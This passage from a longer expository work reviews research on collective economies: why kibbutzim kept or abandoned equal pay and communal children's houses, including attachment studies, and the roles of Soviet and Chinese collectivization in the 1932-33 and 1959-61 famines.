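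The objection is fair against anyone who uses ideology to mean whatever other factors don't explain. It works less well against Abramitzky's use of movement membership, which anyone can look up and which most kibbutzim had settled decades before anyone proposed unequal pay. Diao's own analysis also finds that, other things being equal, a kibbutz in the Artzi movement was about 35 percent less likely to adopt differential wages in any given year than one outside it. Each step up the four-step scale of economic strength lowered the chance by about 24 percent, again with other things equal.

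Diao also questions the insurance theory. Kibbutzim kept equal pay long after the state and private companies had begun to offer insurance, and members who rotated jobs and had the same education were poorly placed to insure one another. Part of this objection can be answered, because no company sells insurance against turning out to be less able than one's peers. The comparison with the *moshav*, a cooperative village in which each family runs its own farm, is harder to answer. Moshavim came to outnumber kibbutzim, although their settlers faced similar risks and did not share equally. Abramitzky explains the difference partly by the greater ideological commitment of kibbutz members, and Diao replies that this reintroduces the ideological explanation that the economic theory was supposed to replace.

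### Did danger keep the kibbutzim equal?

Diao proposes instead that kibbutzim shared equally because they had to defend themselves. Suppose that in a village of a hundred farmers, an hour in the fields produces $20 worth of food, and an hour of guard duty prevents $50 worth of damage, spread evenly over everyone. A farmer who keeps what he grows gains $20 by farming and 50 cents by standing guard, so he farms and the village is poorly defended. If the hundred share their food equally, farming brings him only 20 cents while guard duty still brings him 50, so he stands guard, which is better for the village.

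In this argument, weak incentives to farm, the usual objection to equal sharing, become an advantage when people would otherwise neglect something more valuable. But it assumes that members divide a fixed amount of effort between farming and defence. If they can also rest, and value an hour's rest at more than 50 cents, they will neither farm nor stand guard. Diao replies that the strict rules of kibbutz life, including the ban on teakettles, kept people from resting in private. This theory therefore also relies heavily on social pressure.

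The history of settlement gives the theory some support. Kibbutzim made up half of the 92 Jewish rural settlements that existed before the Arab revolt of 1936 to 1939, and 39 of the 53 founded during it. Diao mapped the likeliest invasion routes into the country and found that, among settlements founded near those routes before independence in 1948, kibbutzim were more often close to the border and on high ground. The pattern weakened after independence, when Israel had a regular army, and disappeared after the peace treaty with Egypt in 1979. Planners clearly valued kibbutzim as outposts, but this may have been because the members were young, single and trained together rather than because of how they divided their income.

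The evidence about the end of equal pay is weaker. Diao followed 223 secular kibbutzim and found that they were slower to reform when attacks nearby had killed more Israeli civilians over the previous six years. An increase of one standard deviation in deaths within 20 kilometres, adjusted for population density, lowered the chance of reform in a given year by about 13 percent. But with other characteristics taken into account, this estimate was only 1.7 times its standard error, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no clear relationship at 30 or 40 kilometres.

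Diao then used rainfall at nearby Palestinian refugee camps to separate danger from other local conditions, reasoning that drought worsened water shortages and provoked attacks. The estimated effect rose from 13 percent to 78 percent. Such a large increase calls for caution, since drought could also affect kibbutz farming or the supply of Palestinian labour in ways that Diao's controls miss. Diao counts only two attacks on kibbutzim between 1986 and 2014, and a kibbutz guard could do little about a bombing in a town 20 kilometres away. Moreover, many kibbutzim gave up equal pay in the early 2000s, during the second Palestinian uprising, when Israeli civilians were in more danger than they had been for years.

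Defence may help explain why Zionist institutions founded and supported so many kibbutzim, and why members of a frontier village felt that they shared a fate. Wealth and movement membership are better supported than defence as explanations for the reforms, and both Abramitzky and his critic present evidence for them.

### Life after equal pay

By 2014, 173 of the 223 secular kibbutzim in Diao's data had adopted differential wages. These figures exclude the religious kibbutzim, which had avoided the financial crisis. Many of them still shared equally when Abramitzky wrote in 2007. No kibbutz that introduced differential wages had returned to equal pay, and some had gone further and given members shares in the kibbutz's businesses.

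The reforms appear to have slowed the loss of members. Abramitzky found that departures fell in the few kibbutzim that moved away from equal sharing in the mid-1990s, and a member of Gesher Haziv said in 2002 that nobody had left since its reform. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were so few early cases and no comparison with kibbutzim that kept equal pay. The surveys are stronger evidence that reform improved members' economic conditions, at least as they saw them.

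In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that kept equal pay rated their kibbutz's work ethic lower than members of reformed kibbutzim rated theirs, but they were happier with its social atmosphere and cultural life. The same differences appeared among kibbutzim of similar wealth. Equal pay may not have caused the better atmosphere, though, because people who value company may be more likely to choose to keep sharing.

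Degania, the first kibbutz, is among those that gave up full equal sharing. Gan Shmuel, founded in 1913, still held its property in common in 2014.

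## How the kibbutzim gave up communal child-rearing

Most kibbutzim moved children into their parents' homes before they stopped paying members equally. Kibbutz children had long eaten, washed, played and slept in children's houses with others their age. In 1994, only 3 of about 260 kibbutzim still kept children there overnight, according to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), a review of seventy years of kibbutz child care. The first kibbutzim introduced differential wages a year later.

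### A day and a night in the children's house

In the 1980s, a kibbutz baby spent its first three months or so with its mother and then moved to an infants' house, which normally held six babies and two caregivers. According to *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1997), the mother then went back to work part-time and came in to feed the baby, while the caregivers gradually took over the rest. From the second year, they looked after the child for about nine hours a day, six days a week. Parents spent from four until eight in the evening with their children, then took them back to the children's house and put them to bed.

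At night, two women watched over all the children under twelve on the kibbutz. They listened through intercoms, usually from the infants' house, and made rounds. Each woman served one week about every six months, so around fifty women took turns. A baby who woke might wait some time before a near stranger arrived.

Earlier generations had lived under stricter rules. Before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after twelve to eighteen children, fed them on a fixed schedule and restricted parents' visits. Children usually spent up to two hours a day with their parents, according to a 2017 account of kibbutz life from the Technion, a university in Haifa. At Kibbutz Hazorea, babies went straight from hospital to the infants' house until 1976. In *Bringing the Children Home*, an interview study by a member of that kibbutz, Peled recalls that her sister-in-law once stood outside the infants'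 house and listened to her son cry from hunger because it was not yet feeding time.

### What the founders wanted

Safety was a major concern in the early settlements. Aviezer and colleagues describe children sleeping in the only brick building and never going hungry, while the adults lived in tents and rationed their own food. C.A.L.L. (2013), a newsletter of the communal movement, gives the parents' tiny rooms as the main reason for children's houses.

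The founders also had social aims. Many came from Eastern European Jewish families in which wives depended on their husbands for money and parents had absolute authority over children. The founders wanted communal care to free women to work on equal terms with men and to let fathers be affectionate instead of authoritarian. They also wanted to weaken family loyalties that competed with loyalty to the kibbutz. They expected children who shared everything with their age group to become better members, and parents to be less inclined to put their own family first. Educators later argued from psychoanalysis that children who slept away from their parents would escape the conflicts with them that Freud had described.

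No known society besides the kibbutzim had infants sleep away from their parents. Aviezer and colleagues cite a worldwide sample of 183 societies in which none did, although many shared child care among several adults during the day.

Some kibbutz members had doubts early on. *Discontent from Within*, a study of kibbutz children's books from the 1940s and 1950s, finds frustration with the sidelining of the family alongside the expected praise for communal life. A few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. Others began doing so in the 1960s and 1970s, and the change sped up in the 1980s. When Iraq fired missiles at Israel in early 1991, kibbutzim that still had communal sleeping sent the children home for safety. At Hazorea, the parents refused to send them back after the war.

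Baram, near the Lebanese border, kept communal sleeping the longest. Its members voted 134 to 27 to end it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*. The news agency JTA reports that they then took more than a year to enlarge the parents' homes. Baram's eighty children moved in with their parents in June 1997.

### Forty-eight infants

Psychologists had meanwhile begun to study how sleeping in a children's house affected attachment, a child's tie to the people it turns to for comfort. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 who slept at home, all aged 14 to 22 months. Both groups spent their days in infants' houses of similar quality. The infants in the two groups had similar temperaments, and their mothers played with them in similar ways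 and had similar schooling, job satisfaction and anxiety about separation.

The researchers used the Strange Situation, a test that puts an infant and its mother through increasingly stressful episodes in an unfamiliar room. The mother leaves twice, for three minutes each time, and observers watch what the infant does when she comes back. A securely attached infant may be upset when she leaves but calms down when she returns. An avoidant infant ignores her or keeps its distance. A resistant, or ambivalent, infant wants to be held but also pushes her away, and may not settle at all.

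Eleven of the 23 communal sleepers and 20 of the 25 home sleepers were securely attached. The rest were ambivalent, except for one insecure infant who fitted no category. The table also shows results from a 1985 study by some of the same researchers, which compared communal sleepers with city infants in day care.

| Year of study | Where infants slept | Infants | Securely attached to mother |
|---|---|---|---|
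| 1985 | Children's house | 85 | 59% |
| 1985 | At home in the city | 36 | 75% |
| 1994 | Children's house | 23 | 48% |
| 1994 | At home on a kibbutz | 25 | 80% |

If sleeping arrangements made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the 1994 study would arise by chance about one time in fifty. With so few infants, though, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 58 percentage points. If the judges had classed two more communal sleepers as secure, the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance. Pairs of judges agreed on only about 82 percent of infants, so two infants could easily have been classed differently. But the judges didn't know where each infant slept, and random mistakes tend to hide a real difference. In the two studies combined, about 56 percent of communal sleepers and 77 percent of the other infants were securely attached. The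 evidence that communal sleepers were less often secure is therefore fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Sagi and colleagues could not assign infants to sleep communally or at home, so parents who kept communal sleeping might have differed from those who had dropped it. That is less likely given that all the communal kibbutzim in the study voted for home sleeping between eight months and two years after the tests, and many had delayed only because they could not afford bigger flats. Other differences could still have affected the results. Aviezer and colleagues note that the most socialist movement kept communal sleeping longest, and that both parents and caregivers were more permissive where children slept at home. Nobody had measured these effects separately.

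The researchers think the infants became ambivalent because their care was inconsistent. A mother who responded quickly all afternoon was out of reach all night, and the women who replaced her changed every week. Infants in the communal group cried about ten times a week on average. This explanation fits the lack of avoidant infants, but it doesn't easily explain the results for fathers. In the 1985 study, 67 percent of communal sleepers were securely attached to their fathers, about the normal rate, even though fathers were just as absent at night. Babies may expect less of fathers at night, but neither study tested this.

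For the 1997 study, Sagi and colleagues interviewed 45 of the mothers about their own childhoods and classed each as secure or insecure from the way she talked about them. Secure mothers usually have secure infants. This held for 16 of the 18 secure mothers whose infants slept at home, but for only 6 of the 13 whose infants slept communally. The researchers conclude that communal nights could override whatever a mother brought to the relationship. Their main comparison, that mother and infant matched in 76 percent of home pairs and 40 percent of communal pairs, is weaker than it looks, because most people in the home group were secure and random pairing would have produced matches about 63 percent of the time.

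### Group care by day

Aviezer and colleagues argue that only the nights were a problem, though critics of the kibbutz had often blamed the whole system of shared care. Infants in the 1994 study who slept at home also spent more than forty hours a week in an infants' house from the age of three or four months, yet they were as likely to be securely attached as city infants. The kibbutz houses rated best in comparisons of Israeli day care, with small groups and one adult to every three or four children. Their main weakness was turnover. A survey in the 1960s found that between a quarter and a third of caregivers left each year.

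Children also became attached to their caregivers. In the 1985 sample, 53 percent of infants were securely attached to them, and these children were more empathic and independent in kindergarten at age five. Attachment to parents did not predict this behaviour. The reviewers suggest that each relationship matters most in its own setting, since kindergarten resembles the infants' house more than a parent's flat.

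Studies of sleep also suggest that children slept worse in the communal dormitories. One followed children aged one to six who moved from a children's house to their parents' home. A year later they slept more soundly, although many of the homes were overcrowded. Some of the improvement may be because they were a year older, but another study found that children at home had longer unbroken sleep than children in communal dormitories.

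Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn (2002), in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, went further and argued that communal sleeping was "predestined" to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. Their data show that it made secure attachment less common, but not that it was bound to end. About half the children who slept communally were still securely attached, and the practice lasted for several generations. Attachment needs presumably did not change between 1930 and 1980, so something else must explain why parents first put up with the system and later rebelled against it.

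### The children as adults

Early observers mostly did not find the lasting damage they expected. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who studied a kibbutz in the 1950s, saw insecurity in the children but thought they became well-functioning adults. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim agreed, though he also reported an "emotional flatness". Both relied largely on impressions. A more systematic study compared kibbutz children with family-raised children from a moshav and traced them again twenty years later. The two groups had similar education and achievements and did equally well as husbands and wives, but some evidence suggested that the kibbutz group found it harder to form intimate friendships.

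Other findings were mixed. Several studies from the 1980s found less intimacy and emotional expression among kibbutz children and teenagers. A 1984 research review found that children who slept in communal children's houses and those who slept in their parents' homes were similar in behaviour problems, social adjustment and self-image. A 1991 study found that adults raised on kibbutzim were as intimate with same-sex friends as adults raised in cities.

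Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran (2020), in *Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood*, set out two competing explanations for the difficulties linked to communal upbringing. If sleeping communally in childhood shapes personality permanently, people who did so should show some difficulty throughout life. If the difficulties came from being watched by a closed peer group, they should fade after people leave for the army at eighteen. The researchers gave questionnaires to 735 adults who had slept in children's houses and 450 who had not grown up on a kibbutz.

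The kibbutz group rated their ability to understand and handle emotions at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for the others. They scored 3.40 for comfort with closeness, compared with 3.53. Each gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, too small to notice in any one person. The groups did not differ in anxiety about relationships or in avoidance. When the researchers divided everyone into fifths by self-esteem, the kibbutz group scored clearly lower on both emotional ability and comfort with closeness only in the bottom fifth. They conclude that most children did well but a vulnerable minority did not.

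This conclusion about the minority is plausible but uncertain. Low self-esteem in a fifty-year-old may itself result from childhood, and the researchers tested many subgroups, which makes chance findings more likely. They recruited people largely through Facebook, including groups for those who grew up on kibbutzim, which may attract people with strong feelings about their upbringing. They also left out 78 volunteers who had grown up on a kibbutz but slept at home, so the study cannot separate the effect of sleeping away from home from that of the rest of a kibbutz childhood.

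### Who wanted the children home

Women led the campaign for home sleeping, and young mothers pressed hardest. Tsvi Benayoun, the economic manager at Baram, voted for the change and told Cockburn (1997), in *End of the kibbutz dream*, that pressure from the mothers was the main reason for it. Yacob Zohar, one of the founders, opposed it and complained that people were thinking of what was best for the parents. Ofra Yechieli, who grew up in Baram's children's house, says in The Independent's *It worked, but there's simply less idealism around now* that the older children wanted to stay but had no vote.

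Many mothers had objected privately for years. Peled interviewed ten women at Hazorea who had raised children under both arrangements. One was delighted when her fourteen-month-old daughter broke a leg, because the night guards could not manage a baby in a cast and the girl came home for three months. Another exaggerated her children's illnesses. A third secretly kept her five-year-old at home and let his younger brother believe he slept in the kindergarten. Several had given in to husbands who believed in the system.

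Only one of the four women who favoured communal sleeping before giving birth had grown up with it, although Peled had expected women raised in children's houses to accept them more readily. The other three had joined the kibbutz as adults, knowing the rules, and welcomed experienced caregivers because their own mothers were far away. Ten women from one kibbutz cannot establish a general pattern, and the sample probably leaves out some of the unhappiest. Some women who refused an interview later told Peled that they considered themselves bad mothers or that their children were angry with them.

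The kibbutz told parents who wanted their children to sleep at home that they could leave, but leaving was hard for a family with no savings and all its friends on the kibbutz. The same barriers that kept skilled members from leaving also kept parents in a system they disliked, until enough of them wanted to change it.

### Why they wanted it

The anthropologist Lionel Tiger and the kibbutz sociologist Joseph Shepher offered a biological answer in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975). They used records of 34,040 members, according to a hostile Kirkus review, and found that women were concentrated in child care and services and took less part in running the kibbutz. Tiger and Shepher believed that the kibbutz had begun with real equality and that women had then chosen to return to family life. They attributed this choice to a "biogrammar", a set of inclinations that evolved when men hunted and women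 looked after children.

Spiro reached a similar conclusion in *Gender and Culture* (1979), after going back to the kibbutz he had studied. He argued that women have a stronger need to parent than men do, and that this difference exists before culture shapes them. He based this partly on differences he had seen between boys and girls born on the kibbutz, but conceded that the data were too limited to settle the question.

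Agassi (1989), in *Gender Equality*, argues that kibbutz women had no equality to abandon, because men had never shared child care, even in the pioneering years. The kibbutz would not hire outsiders to look after its children and considered the job unsuitable for men, so women did it. A 1982 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive reports that about 80 percent of kibbutz women were involved in child care. Until about 1980, teenage girls had to work in the children's houses and boys did not, so differences between the sexes may reflect training. Women had complained for years about their narrow choice of work, and according to Agassi, some turned to their own families because their jobs offered so little.

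This reply is persuasive about the division of labour, but less so about where children slept. Finding the laundry dull gives a woman a reason to want different work, but it isn't obvious why it would make her want her baby at home at night. In the 1994 study, the 23 mothers whose children slept communally rated their job satisfaction at about 7.4 out of 10 on average, which does not suggest great frustration, and their kibbutzim voted for home sleeping soon afterwards. Caregivers mostly supported home sleeping too. Those Peled interviewed described having to hurry away from their own children at bedtime to settle other people's.

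Men may have wanted their children close about as much as women did. Agassi points out that the change needed a majority in assemblies where men usually outnumbered women and were more active. At Baram only 27 people voted against it, so unless very few men came, most of the men there must have voted for it. This fits a parental preference better than a purely maternal one, although some men may have voted to please their wives. Agassi concludes that the kibbutz neither confirms nor refutes the biological theories, because in no kibbutz did men and women ever share both child care and the more valued jobs equally.

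Prosperity helps explain the timing. From the 1960s kibbutzim could afford larger family homes, and the fear of disease and attack that had once justified separate children's houses had eased. Tiger and Shepher later adopted a version of their theory that took these changes into account, arguing that mothers do whatever gives their children the best chances. That meant the brick children's house in the years of danger and the family flat afterwards. Unlike the old version, the new one explains why women accepted the children's houses at first, but it is difficult to prove wrong because it accounts for both accepting the houses and abandoning them.

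Baram was prosperous, with a successful plastics factory, yet it was the last kibbutz to give up communal child-rearing, so wealth alone did not bring about the change. Huqoq, a kibbutz above the Sea of Galilee, was in financial trouble when its young parents demanded to have their children live at home. Its assembly agreed on condition that the kibbutz first enlarge the flats, which meant an indefinite delay, but the parents took the children home anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Communal Living* (1987) reports that Ruti Braten was one of the first to do so, and that her mother, who had helped to build the kibbutz, felt hurt by the implied criticism.

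Opponents at Huqoq predicted that the family would now compete with the group. Yehuda Ben Gigi, a father of young children, said that he and his wife could no longer go to meetings or visit friends in the evening, and that families were eating less often in the dining hall. Young couples there were already buying household goods with money from relatives in the city. But giving up the children's house did not by itself end equal sharing. The few kibbutzim whose children had always slept at home had shared equally for decades, and Baram still paid everyone the same after its children had stopped sleeping in the children's house.

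## Collective farming imposed by communist states

The Soviet and Chinese governments forced nearly every farming household into a collective. Unlike kibbutz members, villagers who disliked the rules could then neither vote to change them nor move to the city.

A collective that members can't leave doesn't have to match what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a member produces 140 and could earn as much outside. A voluntary commune has to match that to keep her, but the managers of a compulsory one can give her 40, provided she can live on it, and spend the other 100 as they please. Compulsion also stops brain drain and adverse selection, because nobody decides whether to belong. But it doesn't stop free riding, and it removes some of the remedies. A compulsory collective can't pick members who believe in it, and threatening to expel an idler is useless if he would be glad to go. Its managers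 also miss the warning that voluntary communes get when things go badly and people start leaving.

### The Soviet drive from 1929

In the mid-1920s about 80 percent of Soviet people were peasants, who ran their own household farms and could sell what they had left after tax. Naumenko (2017), in *The Political Economy of Famine*, traces the end of this system to a dispute over prices. In 1927 the government cut the price it paid for grain. Peasants turned to other crops and to livestock, or kept their grain and waited, and that winter the cities nearly ran short. Officials responded with searches, forced sales and arrests.

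At the end of 1929 Joseph Stalin ordered full collectivization. Households had to hand over their land, animals and tools and work together on collective farms. Naumenko points out in the research summary *Stalin's Famine* that officials can search one collective granary far more easily than a hundred households. Party members from the towns promised tractors and prosperity, and threatened people who held back with the fate of the kulaks, the party's word for better-off peasants, which officials also used for poorer ones who objected. The police deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks in 1930 and 1931.

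In Ukraine, the share of households in collective farms rose from 4 percent in June 1928 to 16 percent in October 1929 and 45 percent in May 1930. In March 1930 Stalin published an article that blamed local officials for using force, and for a few months peasants could leave. Across the Soviet Union, membership fell from more than half of peasant households to about a fifth by September, which suggests that few people had joined willingly. The government then resumed the pressure, and by the summer of 1932 more than 60 percent of households belonged. Later that year it introduced internal passports for townspeople. Most collective farmers did not get them until the 1970s and needed permission to move to a city.

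Many peasants killed their animals before the collective could take them. Suppose a family with a cow worth 100 joins a farm of a hundred households. If they hand over the cow, their share in it is worth 1. If they slaughter it and get 40 for the meat and hide, they are 39 better off, although the village has lost 60. Even a family with nothing against collective farming would gain by killing the cow, and fear of looking like a kulak was another reason to do so. According to official counts, the number of cattle fell from 70.5 million in 1928 to 38.4 million in 1933, horses from 33.5 million to 16.6 million, and sheep and goats from 147 million to 50 million. Many of these animals starved in collective barns, where nobody in particular was responsible for feeding them. The loss of horses, which pulled the ploughs, also hurt later harvests.

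Soviet collective farms divided the harvest unequally, according to the "labour days" credited to each member. A day of skilled work earned more labour days. The farm first delivered the state's quota and set aside seed, fodder and reserves. Members shared the remainder, which in a bad year might be almost nothing.

### How a poor harvest became a famine

About seven million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, roughly 40 percent of them in Ukraine. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) used formerly secret planning documents to correct the government's inflated harvest figures. The table shows their estimates for Ukraine, in millions of tons.

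| Harvest | Grain produced | Grain taken by the state | Share taken | Left in the countryside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 15.5 |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 9.5 |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 4.9 |

The Soviet state took less grain in 1932 than in 1930, but a larger share of a much smaller harvest. That left about half a kilogram a day for each rural Ukrainian, including seed for the next crop. Markevich and colleagues put the rural population's needs at 0.78 kilograms per person. If all the grain had stayed in Ukraine, there would have been 0.79 kilograms a day for everyone there, including townspeople, and the rest of the Soviet Union would still have had about a kilogram per person.

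The margin for Ukraine is thin, since farmers also needed seed and lost perhaps 5 percent of their grain in storage and transport. But people can survive on less than the standard of need, which allows for hard physical work, and peasants normally got about a third of their calories from potatoes, milk and other foods. Even without the requisitions, Ukraine would have gone hungry in 1933, but millions of people need not have died.

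Bad weather explains little of the famine. *The Political Economy of Famine* (Naumenko 2021), the published version of the earlier study, estimates that the weather of 1931 and 1932 should have produced about as much grain as the late-1920s average. It attributes at most 8 percent of Ukraine's excess deaths to weather and up to 52 percent to collectivization. The collectivization figure comes from comparing Ukrainian districts with similar soil, past harvests and weather. More people died in districts where more households had joined collective farms.

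Collective farms could have raised the death toll by producing less or by making it easier for officials to take too much. The 2017 draft favoured lower production, because collectivized districts sowed less land and lost livestock, while the state seems to have taken less grain per head from collective farmers than from others. The area sown fell most where farms had many households, as one would expect if large farms were harder to supervise. In the later summary, Naumenko combines the two explanations: collectivization reduced the harvest, and Stalin, believing that peasants were hiding grain, insisted on deliveries that the reduced harvest could not support.

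Markevich and colleagues also found that, among 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had far more deaths than others with similar grain production per head. The estimates imply that an entirely Ukrainian province would have lost 51 more people per thousand than one with no Ukrainians, when normal mortality was about 21 per thousand. The same pattern appeared among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus. The state also took more grain from Ukrainian provinces than from others with similar harvests, which explains about half of the difference in deaths.

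The researchers calculate that the famine would have killed 92 percent fewer people in Ukraine if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people. This figure overlaps with the 52 percent for collectivization, because officials collectivized Ukrainian districts more intensively and some people died because of both. Nineteen provinces is a small sample, and because no records list famine deaths by ethnicity, the researchers had to infer them from where Ukrainians lived. No document shows that Stalin ordered a famine. But Ukrainians and Russians lived under the same system of collective farms, so the farms alone cannot explain why so many more Ukrainians died.

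In January 1933, as deaths were approaching their peak, the government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving in search of food. Markevich and colleagues found that death rates were sharply lower just across the Ukrainian border in Russia, and they take this as a sign that the closure killed people. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the difference disappears once they account for the number of Ukrainians in each district. Still, trapping starving people very likely raised the death toll.

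### The household plot

At the height of collectivization, officials tried to stop members from keeping their own land or animals. After the famine, the government made concessions. It based each farm's quota on the area the farm was supposed to sow, which made deliveries more predictable, and let members sell surplus food at market prices. A model charter of 1935 allowed most households to keep between a quarter and half a hectare of land, a cow and some smaller animals.

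Families soon depended on these plots. Naumenko cites the memoir of Fedor Belov, a former collective farm chairman, who wrote that peasants got most of their income from their plots and animals, and worked in the collective fields mainly to keep the right to them. From 1939 the government set a minimum number of labour days, and members who fell short could lose their plots. The plot was therefore a kind of wage for collective work and a reason not to leave.

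By the 1970s household plots took up about 3 percent of the sown land and produced roughly a quarter of Soviet farm output. That works out to about eleven times as much per hectare as collective land, but incentives explain only part of the gap. Families grew vegetables and raised pigs and hens, which bring in more per hectare than wheat does, and they fed their animals partly on grain and hay from the collective fields, with or without permission. They also put a lot of labour into each plot. Incentives still mattered, because people who did as little as they could for the collective were willing to work on their own plots after hours.

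### China's communes and the harvest of 1959

Chinese villagers went from household farms to small cooperatives and then to large ones between 1953 and 1957. In 1958 the government merged some 740,000 cooperatives into about 26,000 people's communes of around 5,000 households each. Communes took over private plots and livestock, and mess halls replaced home kitchens. The communes were part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years.

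China's grain output fell from 200 million tons in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, Lin and Yang's 1998 review of the research, treats why the harvest collapsed and why so many people starved as separate questions.

Planning mistakes explain a good part of the collapse. Local officials had reported absurdly large harvests in 1958, and Mao concluded that China had more grain than it needed. The government then cut the area sown with grain by nearly 10 percent. If yields had not changed, this cut alone would have caused about two thirds of the first year's drop in output. Some 41 million workers, often the strongest, had left farming to make steel in the countryside or work in city factories. Natural disasters affected about 15 percent of the sown area from 1959 to 1961, twice as much as in the previous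 three years. But they still affected 13 percent in 1962 and 1963, when output was recovering.

*China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) blames a failure of central planning. The government expected collective farms to be so productive that it could safely move people and materials into industry. In a later study, Li and Yang attributed 61 percent of the fall in output to government policy. About half of that share came from moving resources out of farming, and most of the rest from taking so much grain that villagers were too hungry to work properly.

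### Lin's argument about the right to leave

In *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961* (1990), the economist Justin Yifu Lin instead attributed the collapse mainly to villagers losing the right to leave their collectives in the autumn of 1958. Farm work is hard to supervise because people are spread over many fields, and the effects of careless weeding may not show until the harvest, when they are easy to blame on the rain. Lin therefore argued that a farm collective depends on what he called a self-enforcing contract, which members keep because of how the others would respond if they broke it. While villagers could still leave, they could respond to shirking by going back to farming on their own.

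In the earlier example of repeated dealings, each of the twenty members is 70 better off per season when everybody works, while a single shirker gets 95. Suppose a family farming alone would be 60 better off, less than in the collective because it lacks shared animals and irrigation. If one member shirks and the others respond by leaving, the collective ends and the shirker also has to farm alone. He gains 25 once but loses 10 in every later season. He will therefore work if each season matters to him at least 71 percent as much as the one before.

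If nobody can leave a collective, members can't punish a shirker by leaving. Lin describes this as a change from a repeated game, in which people's behaviour affects how others treat them later, to a one-time game, in which it does not. In a one-time game, each member always does better by shirking, so everyone shirks and output collapses. On this account, forcing reluctant villagers to stay also led those who had been working willingly to shirk.

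The *Journal of Comparative Economics* devoted much of a 1993 issue to the debate over Lin's theory. Some critics thought he had the logic backwards. Villagers who can't leave still meet every season, and they can respond to a shirker by shirking too. If all twenty shirk permanently, the shirker loses 70 per season instead of 10, and the threshold drops from 71 percent to 26 percent, as in the original example. Dong and Dow (1993) argued in *Does Free Exit Reduce Shirking in Production Teams?* that free exit lets people escape punishment. Another contributor, Bentley MacLeod, argued that a collective has to make members lose something by leaving, because otherwise they can shirk for a season and then quit.

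The disagreement is over which threat people would believe. A family that leaves a failing collective helps itself, so its neighbours have good reason to take the threat seriously. Villagers who punish a shirker by idling together hurt themselves, and every spring they would all gain by forgiving him and starting again. If he expects them to relent, he has little to fear. Lin's argument holds as long as villagers would not really carry out the threat to idle.

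Laboratory evidence is mixed. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, had pairs of people work on a joint project for 32 rounds. Each partner could see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the other had worked, and success depended partly on luck. The researchers varied how attractive it was to leave and work alone. Pairs with high barriers to leaving did better overall, because in the other pairs people often left needlessly, partly from fear that their partner was about to go. But the barriers did not change how hard people worked on the joint project, which is the effect Lin and his critics disagree about. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite other experiments in which people cooperated more when they could leave.

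Kung (1993), in *Transaction costs and peasants' choice of institutions*, challenged Lin on the facts instead. The cooperatives of 1955 to 1958 supervised their members, so they did not rely on the threat of departure, and officials did not respect the right to leave. Some households left in the winter of 1956 to 1957, but the party campaigned against withdrawals the following summer. If villagers had no real right to leave before 1958, losing it cannot explain why output collapsed in 1959.

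Lin and Yang report in their review that the two sides came to agree that ending the right to leave had reduced productivity. But Kung disagreed, and Lin was reviewing his own theory. The best evidence for the theory is that farm productivity (output relative to land, labour and other inputs) fell suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. Bad weather and the steel campaign ended within a few years, so they could not have kept it low for so long. Lin and Yang also rule out the huge size of the communes, because productivity did not recover after the government put small teams in charge of farming.

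However, other restrictions lasted just as long as the ban on leaving. Villages had to deliver grain at low official prices, could rarely trade freely, and had to grow their own grain even on land better suited to other crops. Lin and a co-author calculated that growing the wrong crops changed the productivity of land by less than 3 percent in any year, so that policy probably mattered little. Nobody has separated the effect of the ban on leaving as clearly from the effects of the other restrictions.

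### Who starved in China, and why

Estimates of deaths in China's famine range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The table shows deaths per thousand people in five provinces or cities and in China as a whole, from official statistics that Lin and Yang compiled.

| Place | 1956–57 average | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 11.7 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 68.6 |
| Sichuan | 11.3 | 25.2 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
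| Guangdong | 9.8 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| Jilin | 8.3 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Shanghai | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| China | 11.1 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 25.4 |

One explanation for China's famine is that people overate in the communal mess halls. When a hundred households eat from a common store, a family that eats an extra kilogram of rice uses up only ten grams of its own share. Overeating is also easier than shirking work, because it takes no skill and everyone eats together. One villager told anthropologists that people ate whether or not they were hungry and finished six months' worth of rice in twenty days. The economists Gene Hsin Chang and Guanzhong James Wen argued that such waste started the famine in 1958, despite a good harvest. The political scientist Dali Yang found that famine was more severe in provinces where more people ate in mess halls.

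Lin and Yang doubt that the mess halls were decisive. Most communes opened their kitchens around harvest time in the autumn of 1958, so villagers had little time to cause a famine that year by overeating, and death rates fell in 16 of 28 provinces. Provincial leaders may also explain the link between mess halls and deaths, because zealous leaders both opened more halls and sent more grain to the central government. Sichuan's leaders put five million people to work moving grain out of the province while its villagers were starving. These are sound reasons for doubt, but nobody has measured how much food the halls wasted, so they could still have made the famine considerably worse.

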